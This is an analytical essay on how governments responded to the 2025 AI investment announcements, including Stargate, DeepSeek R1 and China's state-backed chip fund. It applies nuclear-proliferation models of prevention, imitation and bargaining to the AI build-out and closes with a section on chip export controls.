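# How governments reacted to the AI investment announcements of 2025, from Stargate and DeepSeek to the Chinese and Gulf build-outs

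## The announcements of 2025 and what each one showed

Governments have competed over artificial intelligence (AI) for years, but in 2025 the investment behind that competition became unusually public. In January, a Chinese state-backed fund, an American data-center venture called Stargate and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention around the world within about ten days. In May, OpenAI, the American company at the center of Stargate, announced a project in the United Arab Emirates. Each event suggested that some country would soon have much more AI, which Washington and Beijing both regard as a source of economic growth and military strength. That gave other governments a reason to react.

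Scholars of nuclear weapons have long studied a similar situation. A nuclear program takes years to finish, and rivals can often detect it before then. When a state seeks a capability that would change the balance of power, formal and historical models of proliferation predict three responses. A rival may try to stop or slow the program (prevention), build a capability of its own (imitation), or offer concessions in exchange for limits (bargaining). For any of these, the rival must be able to tell roughly what the investing state is doing. In 2025 that was easier for some announcements than for others, because the evidence ranged from promises of money to a working product and buildings under construction in Texas.

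### The order of events

The Chinese fund was announced first, on 19 January, according to the Chatham House commentary *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, put the fund's initial capital at $8.2 billion.

On 21 January, the day after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank; and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. The partners said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI.

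DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that began as a side project of a hedge fund, released its R1 model the same month. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. By 24 January the American investor Marc Andreessen had called it one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen. Investors took fright on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 18% of its market value that day, or $589 billion, according to Charles Mok of Stanford in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The shares rose about 9% the next day but were still roughly a tenth below their price before the fall.

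In May, OpenAI announced a Gulf project, Stargate UAE, in collaboration with the White House, according to Fox Business in *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. The Emirates already had a stake in the American project through MGX, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund that was among Stargate's first investors. A campus abroad that runs on American chips also depends on export licenses, the government permits a company needs to sell controlled products to another country.

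Chatham House reports that observers took China's fund as a response to tighter American controls on chip exports. The fund cannot have been a reply to Stargate, because it came two days earlier. Stargate was not a reply to R1 either, because builders had been working on its Texas site since the spring of 2024.

### Compute, chips and gigawatts

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI models and to answer queries with the finished models, which is called inference. Both run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia releases a faster generation every year or two, so analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that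 all the AI chips in the world came to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Companies describe the size of data centers in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. One building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, supplies 103 megawatts (about a tenth of a gigawatt) to some 50,000 Nvidia chips and the equipment around them. That is roughly two kilowatts per chip, running continuously, or about what an electric kettle draws. The power supply thus limits how many chips a site can hold. Developers also have to arrange it first, often before they know which chips they will install. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites will burn natural gas on the premises so that their builders do not have to wait for a grid connection.

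Gigawatt figures commonly mislead in two ways. First, some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment (IT power), while others count everything the site consumes, including cooling and lighting. The full Abilene campus is 0.82 gigawatts by the first measure and 1.2 by the second. Second, newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a gigawatt provides more compute at a later site. Epoch projects about 1 million H100-equivalents for Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts, but 4.2 million for a 2-gigawatt site in Shackelford County, Texas, that should be complete in late 2028. That is about two and a half times as much compute per gigawatt.

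OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* equates the $500 billion with 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt. Epoch estimates that the seven American sites total a little over 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak electricity demand. With the chips Epoch expects, they would hold as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

### Pledges of money

A pledge mostly shows foreign governments who is backing a program. China's fund is a joint venture between Guozhi Investment, a state-backed manager in Shanghai, and the third China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which invests in chips. Officials abroad could conclude that Beijing was putting state capital behind AI, but they could not work out how many chips or data centers would follow, because the fund's business is buying stakes in companies.

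Stargate's headline figure of $500 billion was about sixty times the state-backed fund's $8.2 billion in starting capital, but it was only what a group of private companies hoped to raise and spend. Trump offered them faster access to power and help with permits, but no federal cash.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) worded the promise carefully, saying that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately." SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX supplied the first equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Son gave a longer deadline at the White House, promising to reach $500 billion within five years. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI, quickly wrote that the partners did not have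 the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied it. Musk was not a neutral witness, but his doubts about the financing held up better than the promise of immediate spending.

Six months later the venture had not completed a single data-center deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TipRanks' *SoftBank and OpenAI's $500B AI project struggles to launch*. In February 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled* (Gardizy, 2026) reported in The Information that it had no staff. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls* gives more of that account. The partners reportedly quarreled over who was responsible for what, and OpenAI then tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses. The account rests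 on three anonymous people involved, and the companies declined to comment. If the account is right, the joint venture can hardly have deployed $100 billion.

What replaced it was a set of two-way contracts. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts with OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, in which OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million. By then the word "Stargate" had also changed its meaning. OpenAI was using it for its entire infrastructure effort, which took in contracts with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave, so anyone who followed the project by name was adding up different things in different months. The quantities changed too, from dollars to gigawatts and from gigawatts planned to gigawatts "secured":

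| Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Spending that the partners intended over four years |
| January 2025 | $100 billion | Spending that they said would begin at once |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW | Planned capacity, at sites in every stage of preparation |
| April 2026 | More than 10 GW | Capacity that OpenAI called secured, most of it not yet operating |
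| September 2026 | 0.62 GW | IT power that Oracle had delivered at Abilene |

The 7-gigawatt figure comes from OpenAI (2025), which in September announced five new sites and a "clear path" to securing the full commitment by the end of that year. The Decoder reports that OpenAI missed that target with Oracle and SoftBank and turned to Amazon, Google and others for capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed the 10-gigawatt mark, adding more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. That total counts agreements rather than finished data centers, since nobody builds 3 gigawatts in 90 days. In the same month, Epoch found that only one of the seven American sites was operating.

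OpenAI did find partners and sites for a very large build-out, though not through the company that Trump unveiled. A foreign government that took the $500 billion pledge literally in January 2025 would have overestimated the next year's spending, but dismissing it, as Musk did, would have meant missing contracts for several gigawatts.

### A model that outsiders could test

DeepSeek announced a finished product, R1, and published it openly, so anyone with suitable hardware could download and run it. Microsoft and the search company Perplexity were soon offering it on their own platforms. Foreign governments could have their own engineers test the model's quality instead of relying on DeepSeek's claims. Mok reports that R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on benchmarks at a price 90% lower, although the more expensive o1 Pro still gave better answers. This is strong evidence that a Chinese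 company had come close to the best American systems, but not that it had passed them.

The cost was much harder to check. The figure that shook investors, less than $6 million, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, the general-purpose model that R1 builds on, not R1 itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a slowed version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, just under two months on that cluster, and smaller later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version and about 80 more to train R1, and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare data. At the same rental price, R1's additional cost comes to just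 under $300,000.

DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas, which predict the computation a model needs from its size and the amount of text in its training, and arrived at about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It concludes that DeepSeek did not escape the known relation between scale and cost. The company was still efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta with comparable or worse performance, which took 30.84 million hours on the faster H100, eleven times as many as V3.

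But a credible figure for one training run is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending. The V3 report excludes earlier research and test runs, and it prices chips at an hourly rental rate, though the company had been buying them for years. Mok cites reports of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at a cost of close to $80 million, and of a cluster of 50,000 H800s. His estimate of $50 million for the H800s is probably a slip, since it would mean $1,000 a chip, an eighth of what he allows for the older A100. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the earlier stages of development could have cost "north of $1 billion." Nobody outside the company could confirm how many chips it had or how much it had spent in total, and the highest cost figure is about 180 times the lowest.

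A foreign government could misread DeepSeek's costs in either direction. If it believed that $6 million buys a frontier model, it would conclude that dozens of countries could soon have one and that denying chips to a rival is pointless. If it believed only the billion-dollar estimate, it might overlook how much DeepSeek had done with restricted hardware. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was no obstacle, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

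The fall in Nvidia's shares provides less evidence than it seemed to at the time. DeepSeek had published the V3 cost figure in December, about a month before the crash. The difference on 27 January was that more investors were paying attention, and within a day many of them had begun to reconsider.

### Construction in Texas

When Ellison told the White House audience that data centers in Texas were already under construction, he was describing a project older than Stargate. OODAloop's *OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Secures $11.6 Billion in Funding* reports that OpenAI struck a deal with Oracle in the spring of 2024 to use the Abilene site. Epoch AI's dated log of the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, shows that land clearing had begun by the end of that May, almost eight months before the announcement. Part of what the world took to be a new American commitment was therefore already visible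 in commercial satellite images.

A data center of this size is hard to hide. Its chips give off so much heat that the operator has to place large cooling units around the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's analysts count the units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to infer how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they check the result against building permits and company statements, then convert power into compute and cost.

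On this evidence, the first of Abilene's eight buildings was fully running by late September 2025, some sixteen months after land clearing began. The second followed in December and two more around May 2026. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch puts the capital cost of those six at $23.4 billion, less than 5% of the promised $500 billion. Counting cooling and other overheads, their capacity is about 0.9 of the planned 10 gigawatts. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at the site.

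The last two buildings are less certain. Epoch's log lists them as operating from 1 November 2026, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts, but its analysts extrapolated that date from the pace of earlier buildings. Later that month Oracle was still describing the campus as almost ready, according to *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Rep. Arrington's office had promised all eight buildings by mid-2026 in a 2025 fact sheet. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the next campus, in Shackelford County, was still under construction when Texas approved its gas plant on 19 November.

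Construction is the most informative of the 2025 signals for an observing state because it reveals a quantity and a date more than a year in advance. A lack of construction can also expose a weak announcement. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that SoftBank had broken ground on a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, and that it was on track to start operating in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch's analysts found some cleared land there but no large-scale data-center construction.

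Analysts can still overstate what they see. In its survey of 17 April 2026, Epoch counted four working buildings at Abilene because four looked finished from above. Five days later Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, the equivalent of two buildings, and Epoch revised its log. Jacobs notes in *A new map reveals the true scale* that estimates based on cooling equipment can also vary by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Plans change too. OpenAI's September total included a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, but in March 2026 Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the companies had dropped it after long negotiations over financing.

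The larger limit is coverage. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty-odd giant sites Epoch was tracking in July 2026 held about 27% of the world's AI compute, and that only three of the top sixty were in China. Some of that imbalance reflects a real American lead, but some may arise because Epoch finds its sites largely through company announcements, news reports and databases, which show American building more clearly than Chinese.

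## What models of nuclear proliferation predict about visible investment

A foreign government that followed the construction at Abilene had more than a year to respond before the first building was running. A state whose rival is building a nuclear weapon also has time to respond, because the bomb adds little to the rival's military strength until it works. Political scientists have built mathematical models of how states use that time.

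*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) offers the model closest to the events of 2025. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military spending, whereas many scholars had treated them as something that happens to states, as when one economy outgrows another, and as sufficient to cause a preventive war. A rival can deter a state from spending, so whether the shift happens depends partly on what the rival can see. In the model, military spending improves the odds of victory only after a delay, during which the rival can attack. Replying on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, a scholar whose work the paper had challenged identified this delay as its key innovation.

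### The choice to invest and the choice to attack

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the investing state is the target (T) and the observing state is the deterrer (D). In each of two periods they can divide a prize worth 1, which stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory or influence, or fight over it. The investing state can expect w_T(0) from a war with its present weapons and a larger amount, w_T(1), with the new capability. The observing state can expect w_D(0) from fighting a rival that does not yet have the capability. War destroys part of the prize, so w_T(0) and w_D(0) add up to less than 1, and the shortfall, 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0), is the part destroyed.

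The game then runs in four steps:

1. The investing state decides in secret whether to pay k for the new capability, which will be ready in the second period.
2. If it has paid, the observing state finds proof with probability p. If it has not paid, there is nothing to find. Proof is therefore always reliable, but a lack of proof can mean either an innocent rival or a well-hidden program.
3. The observing state attacks or offers the investing state a share of the prize. It has no reason to offer more than the rival could get by fighting, which for now is w_T(0).
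4. If there was no attack, the capability arrives and the observing state has to offer w_T(1). An attack keeps the offer at w_T(0).

The outcome depends on how much the investing state gains if nobody stops it. That gain is δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)], where δ is slightly below 1 because both states value the future somewhat less than the present. The prize is fixed, so the observing state loses exactly what the investing state gains.

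Investing does not pay if

δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k

because the capability then costs at least as much as it brings in. The investing state leaves it alone, whatever its rival can see.

Attacking does not pay if

δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0)

because the observing state would lose more in the war than it would by letting the rival arm. An investing state that knows this can build in full view.

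The remaining possibility is that investing would pay and that attacking a proven investor would pay too. Then detection deters if

(1 − p) δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k

The investing state pays k whether or not its program is detected, but it gains only if the observing state misses the program, which happens with probability 1 − p. If the observing state detects the program and attacks, the investing state loses only k, because the observing state would have offered it only w_T(0) in peace.

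When investment is perfectly visible (p = 1), the left side of this last condition is zero, so detection always deters and war never happens in the model. Peace can take two forms. The investing state does not build if the observing state would attack, but it does build, and the observing state tolerates it, if an attack would do the observing state more harm than good.

War becomes possible when p is too low for detection to deter. Neither state can then settle on a fixed plan. If the investing state always built, the observing state would always attack, and building would be pointless. If it never built, the observing state would stop worrying, and a secret program would pay. So each side has to be unpredictable. Writing G for the gain and c for the cost of war, the investing state builds with probability

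q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)G/c)

and an observing state that has found no proof refrains from attacking with probability

r = k / ((1 − p)G)

### A worked example

If δ is 0.9, w_T(0) is 0.3, w_T(1) is 0.6 and k is 0.05, the gain is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.27, more than five times k, the cost of the program. If war would cost 0.2, which is less than the gain, the observing state would attack a state proven to have invested.

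If the other state can detect a program 90% of the time, a secret program brings in 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 on average, less than its cost of 0.05, so the investing state does not build and neither state fights. The break-even detection rate is about 81.5%.

At a detection rate of 50%, a secret program brings in 0.135 on average, and the investing state builds with probability 0.85. The observing state attacks whenever it finds proof. When it finds none, it still attacks 63% of the time, because it sees a 74% chance that its rival has hidden a program. At that level of suspicion, attacking and waiting are equally good, since 0.74 × 0.27 is 0.2, the cost of war. Overall, war breaks out with probability 0.79, and in about 12% of wars the attacked state had built nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the evidence of a weapons program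 was ambiguous.

The table applies the same formulas to other detection rates and to a more expensive war.

| Cost of war | Chance of detecting a program | Chance that the state invests | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that built nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 74% | 81% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 85% | 79% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 93% | 77% | Under 1% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0% | 0% | No wars |
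| 0.6 | Any | 100% | 0% | No wars |

With war at 0.2, better detection does little to prevent war until detection passes 81.5%, at which point war disappears. Below that threshold, better detection makes investment more common. An observing state with good intelligence is reassured when it detects nothing, which gives the investing state more room to exploit its trust.

Secrecy also doesn't benefit the investing state on average. At a detection rate of 50%, it gets 0.57 over the two periods, the same as if it never built. The observing state gets 1.13, compared with 1.33 if detection deterred its rival from building, so better intelligence would help it much more than it would hurt its rival.

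If the observing state would lose 0.6 in a war instead of 0.2, it would be giving up 0.6 to prevent a loss of 0.27. It therefore does not attack, however good the intelligence is, and the investing state builds openly. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could harm each far more than the other's data centers are likely to. The absence of an attack between nuclear powers is therefore consistent with the model, but it is only weak support, because almost any theory would predict peace between them. An attack by one nuclear power on the other's data centers would count against the model. So would a case in which a weak state built openly and was not attacked, even though a strong rival had proof of the program, had a lot to lose from it, and could have destroyed it with little loss to itself.

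The two-period game may understate the appeal of attacking, because a rival's new capability usually lasts. Debs and Monteiro also analyze a version with no final period, in which an attack sets the program back by a certain number of periods and the investing state can then start again. With the numbers above and a war cost of 0.6, the observing state still tolerates the program if an attack would delay it by only one period, but attacking becomes worthwhile if the delay would be two or more. Detection also has to reach about 98% to deter investment, because a capability that lasts is worth more to its owner. Only a war cost of 2.7 or more, nearly three times the whole prize for one period, rules out an attack no matter how long the delay. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, but an airstrike on a country without nuclear weapons or strong allies might not, and states have bombed nuclear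 plants in such countries before.

Debs and Monteiro also found that more effective attacks are more likely to hit states that had not invested in weapons. If an attack would do lasting damage, states invest less often for fear of one, but an observing state without proof strikes as often as before.

### Bombs and data centers

To apply the model to AI, one has to put values on p, the power shift and k, and each raises a difficulty.

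In 2025, detection was close to certain for the Abilene site and less likely for large Chinese sites, few of which appear in Epoch AI's survey. DeepSeek released R1 when it was finished, so most foreign governments had little warning and could no longer prevent it. Debs and Monteiro call a capability that a rival discovers only on completion a fait accompli, and in their model states are tempted to invest in secret because they hope to present one.

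The shift in power from AI investment is harder to estimate. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018), a weak state with only a few nuclear weapons can undercut a stronger rival's conventional forces. A country's first bomb is a sudden change with a known effect, whereas compute grows in installments, and no one has measured how much another gigawatt would change what a country could win by fighting. A rival that believes the effect is small will not attack, even if it would lose little by attacking.

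The cost k differs most from its nuclear counterpart because a data center can earn income, which is why companies build most of them, while a bomb earns none. If the program in the example also earned a commercial return of 0.1, which an attack would wipe out, a successful secret program would be worth 0.37 instead of 0.27. The detection rate needed to deter it would rise from 81.5% to about 86.5%. If the return covered the whole cost, a government would want the data center even if it had no military value.

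The model also has a single decision-maker on each side, but Stargate had several. A government that wanted to deter the project would have had to threaten the United States over companies' decisions. Threats may work less well if those who choose to invest would not have to fight.

### An observing state that waits

In the two-period model, the observing state looks for proof once and then decides. In reality it can keep watching. Bas and Coe (2016) model this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* and find that the state waits to attack until the program's success seems imminent. Attacking earlier risks an unnecessary war, and waiting is safe as long as the program is far from a weapon.

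Bas and Coe divide a weapons program into two stages. In each period, a first-stage program has some chance of advancing to the second stage, and a second-stage program has some chance of producing a weapon. The observing state sometimes learns which stage the program is in. It attacks if the program is in the second stage, and if the program is still in the first, its suspicion that the program has advanced drops to zero. In most periods it may learn nothing, and its suspicion grows because the program has had more time to advance.

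How far suspicion grows depends on which stage takes longer. Suppose a program has a 10% chance each year of reaching the second stage, and then a 20% chance each year of producing a weapon. After one year without news, the observing state should put the probability of a second-stage program at 8%. The probability rises to 26% after five years and 36% after ten, but it never passes 44%. The model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once, so years without one are also evidence that the program is still in the first stage. If the two chances are reversed, the probability is 59% after five years and 80% after ten, and it eventually approaches certainty. A state that attacks once the probability passes 50% would never attack the first program on suspicion alone, but it would attack the second after four years without news.

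Because the observing state tolerates the first stage, a state that wants the weapon always invests unless it has a deal. Bas and Coe conclude that better monitoring may therefore encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their article, explains that a well-informed observer is more likely to catch a program that is close to success, but also more likely to discover that a program has made little progress, which can make it complacent. Debs and Monteiro found that better detection makes war less likely and, above a certain point, prevents investment altogether. The results differ because the observing state in Debs and Monteiro's model attacks as soon as it has proof that the rival has invested, while in Bas and Coe's model, proof that a program is at an early stage gives it a reason to relax.

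Bas and Coe also examined 219 historical cases, according to Chicago Policy Review. Preventive attacks followed in about 6% of the cases where estimates put a nuclear program less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks, so the difference in attack rates rests on a small number of events.

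If governments treat AI like a nuclear program, they should mostly watch in the early years and act late. But "late" is hard to define for AI. A nuclear program has a recognizable end point, the first working weapon, and intelligence agencies can estimate how far away it is. No government has defined an equivalent for data centers or models. An observing state could keep waiting because it never recognizes the end point, or act too early because it mistakes an impressive product for the end point.

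The theory also concerns war, which is expensive. A government might act much earlier if it had a less expensive option, so separate models deal with ways to slow a rival without war, such as refusing to sell it chips.

### Buying restraint

An observing state can also offer its rival a better deal in return for not building. In the two-period model it never does, because the game ends before it could reward its rival for holding back. In the version without a final period, it can offer its rival more than w_T(0) in every period as long as it sees no evidence of a program, and stop making these offers if evidence appears.

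Debs and Monteiro found that such a deal often fails because the investing state demands more than the observing state will give. Suppose that war is so destructive that nobody would ever attack, and that the observing state detects a program 90% of the time. The investing state has 0.3 of the prize now and would have 0.6 after building. To stay out, it would demand at least 0.568 in every period. The observing state would give at most 0.543, since beyond that it would rather keep more now and face a stronger rival later. They reach no deal, and the investing state builds.

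The result changes if the program's cost, k, rises from 0.05 to about 0.29 or higher, because giving up the program then saves the investing state enough money for the two sides to agree on a price. When k is above 2.7, the investing state would not build anyway, so the observing state has no reason to pay. A deal is therefore possible only when k is between about 0.29 and 2.7. At the low end of that range, the observing state would hand over about 0.24 of the prize in every period to avoid losing 0.3. The price falls as k rises, to about 0.17 when k is 1.

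Spaniel (2019) reached a similar conclusion with another bargaining model. States do not build if the threat of preventive war is credible or the cost is large enough. When their incentives fall in a middle range, the declining state immediately offers concessions in proportion to what the program is worth, and the rising state accepts them. Debs and Monteiro are more pessimistic, showing that even very patient states can fail to reach a deal, because a patient state values the future gains from a weapon more highly and demands more for giving them up.

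Commercial income makes a bargain over AI harder to reach. A state that expects its data centers to pay for themselves saves nothing by giving them up, so it behaves like an investing state whose program costs very little. The observing state would have to compensate it for lost revenue as well as lost power.

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, predict that states make deals early, when a nuclear program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. According to the abstract, they tested this against the record of deals over nuclear programs and found support. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict but has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep building. The gap in the middle probably reflects the waiting in their earlier model, since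 a program can be too advanced for sanctions to stop it but not yet advanced enough for a threat of war to be believable.

Bas and Coe also hold that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. In Spaniel's middle range, the rising state would build if there were no deal, and the declining state makes concessions to prevent that. If Bas and Coe are right, neither Washington nor Beijing will make concessions to limit the other's AI program unless one of them is prepared to inflict serious harm in the absence of a deal. If Spaniel is right, a deal could happen without any such threat, provided that building is expensive enough.

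Some states may start a nuclear program partly to trade it away for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment describes countries that bargain with "nuclear latency," the ability to build a weapon without having built one. A stronger country may give in to their demands if it fears the weapon and believes their promise not to build it. Often a state that was determined to build a weapon settles for a bargain because of outside pressure or technical trouble. A government that did the same with AI would advertise what it was about to achieve and offer to stop, since a hidden program would give it no leverage.

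### Imitation and short chains

In the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Bas and Coe, the observing state can attack, tolerate the other state's program or offer concessions, but it cannot build a weapon of its own. The idea that it might build one comes from the history of the bomb. In reactive proliferation, one state's program makes another feel less secure, so the second state starts its own. If that program alarms a third state, and so on, the result is a cascade.

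The usual account of proliferation includes several cases in which one state's bomb led a rival to build its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test, and Pakistan followed India in 1998. But these chains have been short, and no state has acquired a bomb in answer to Pakistan's. Eight decades after the first test, only nine states have nuclear weapons, many fewer than there would be if every program reliably set off another. Japan and South Korea have lived near a nuclear-armed China since 1964 and a nuclear-armed North Korea since 2006, and neither has built a bomb.

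The short chains have at least two explanations, with different implications for AI. One is that states want the bomb less often than fear of their rivals would suggest. Arms Control Wonk's *War and Proliferation* (2011), a blog post, recommends the work of Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who thinks security matters greatly but doesn't explain the behavior of some states in dangerous regions. The other explanation is that many states would have liked a bomb and the United States stopped them. Bell (2023) credits American military and economic power, the country's position in civilian nuclear energy, and a domestic consensus that made its promises and threats believable over decades.

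If few states built nuclear weapons because most did not want them very much, few might copy an American or Chinese AI program either. But if the United States held them back, the nuclear record is a poor guide to what states do when nobody stops them. No treaty forbids governments to build AI data centers, and American companies are eager to supply the chips. We should therefore expect more imitation than in the nuclear case, although for many countries it will mean buying from the leading country.

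Governments also risk little by announcing that they will imitate another country's AI program. Such an announcement attracts investors, whereas announcing a nuclear weapons program invites sanctions or worse. An AI announcement is therefore weak evidence that a government will build what it announced.

### Signs of each response

Each prediction implies acts that outsiders can observe, and each has a common substitute that looks similar but has a different purpose.

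| Response | What one would observe | What one could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention by force | A strike, sabotage or specific threat against AI facilities, intended to stop the capability before it matures | Damage to a data center in a war that began for other reasons |
| Prevention by denial | New limits on chips, manufacturing tools or computing services that the rival needs, at a cost to the country that imposes them | Rules that protect a country's own users but leave the rival's program untouched |
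| Imitation | A new or enlarged program to build the same kind of capability, with money, land or power committed to it | An old plan with a new name, or a promise without a budget |
| Bargaining for restraint | Concessions in return for limits on the rival's program, with some way to check that it keeps to them | A supply bargain, in which one state gives another more capability in exchange for money, alignment or security conditions |

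Bargains for restraint and supply bargains are easy to confuse because both can involve chips, conditions and a signed agreement. A bargain for restraint leaves the other state with less capability than it would have built, while a supply bargain leaves it with more. A deal that exchanges chips for minerals can ease tension between two rivals without limiting anyone's AI program, and the models of restraint do not explain it.

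Some acts belong in more than one row. A government could restrict exports of its best chips, which is denial, and offer to relax the restriction if the rival accepted limits, which is bargaining for restraint. If it relaxes the restriction in exchange for something unrelated to AI, only the restriction fits the theory.

### Four checks on whether an act was a reaction

Many governments announced AI policies in 2025, and some would have done so without Stargate or DeepSeek. The more of the following checks an act passes, the stronger the case that it was a reaction.

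An act must come after the signal that supposedly caused it. This rules out some explanations, including the idea that China's state-backed fund was a response to Stargate, which came later. The relevant date is when the other government learned of the investment, which may be before the public announcement, as could have happened with Abilene. Large programs take time to prepare, so a detailed budget that appears within days of a signal was probably started before it.

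If these models apply to AI, officials should have cited rivals' investments when justifying their own. The best evidence comes from documents written to persuade colleagues, such as budget requests and legal justifications, and from statements that were awkward to make. Speeches are weaker evidence because a minister who wants money for a data center has reason to mention a foreign rival whether or not the rival influenced the decision. Silence is weak evidence that a government did not react, since it may not want to admit that a competitor alarmed it.

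The act should depart from the government's earlier plans. If a government had already set aside $2 billion and approved a total of $10 billion after the signal, only the additional $8 billion could be a reaction. If it only renamed the $2 billion, there was no reaction to measure. This check is the most demanding of the four because it needs a record of what the government intended before the signal. It is often also the most useful, and it can reveal a reaction that officials never mentioned, such as moving a deadline to an earlier date.

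Finally, domestic politics, prestige or lobbying should not explain the act better. This check comes from *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996), which called the consensus that states build the bomb for national security "dangerously inadequate." South Asian Voices, a website about the region's strategic affairs, lists Sagan's three models. In the security model, a state seeks the bomb to protect itself from foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, the program serves politicians and officials who benefit from it. In the norms model, having or renouncing the weapon symbolizes the state's modernity and identity.

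All three models carry over to AI. A government may fund a data center because it fears dependence on a rival, because a chip company or a regional politician lobbied for it, or because a modern country is supposed to have one. The details of the program can help distinguish these motives. A government worried about dependence should care who controls the chips and whether the supplier can cut off access. If lobbying is the better explanation, the money should go to the companies and regions that asked for it, even where the security benefit is small. A government seeking prestige may care more about announcing a national model than about how well the model works.

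These motives can also work together. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several historical cases, concludes that domestic politics and norms influence nuclear decisions but that security concerns shape both. An official may win a budget battle only because a foreign program has frightened the legislature. Similarly, a rival's build-out could explain why a government offered a subsidy, and lobbying could explain which company received it.

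## Restrictions on chip exports and on the DeepSeek app

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, members of Congress from both parties demanded tighter limits, and some also wanted to keep DeepSeek's products off American computers. The two demands often appeared in the same letter, but only the chip limits could slow China's AI program.

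### Denial in place of war

In one version of the earlier worked example, the observing state would lose 0.27 from a rival's program and 0.6 from a war, so it let the rival build. Suppose it could also withhold something the rival needs, such as chips, and that this would cut its loss by a third, to 0.18. Denial would then be worth up to 0.09, no matter how destructive a war would be. The observing state would also have less reason to wait than in Bas and Coe's model, because withholding chips from a program that turns out to be harmless costs it only some export revenue.

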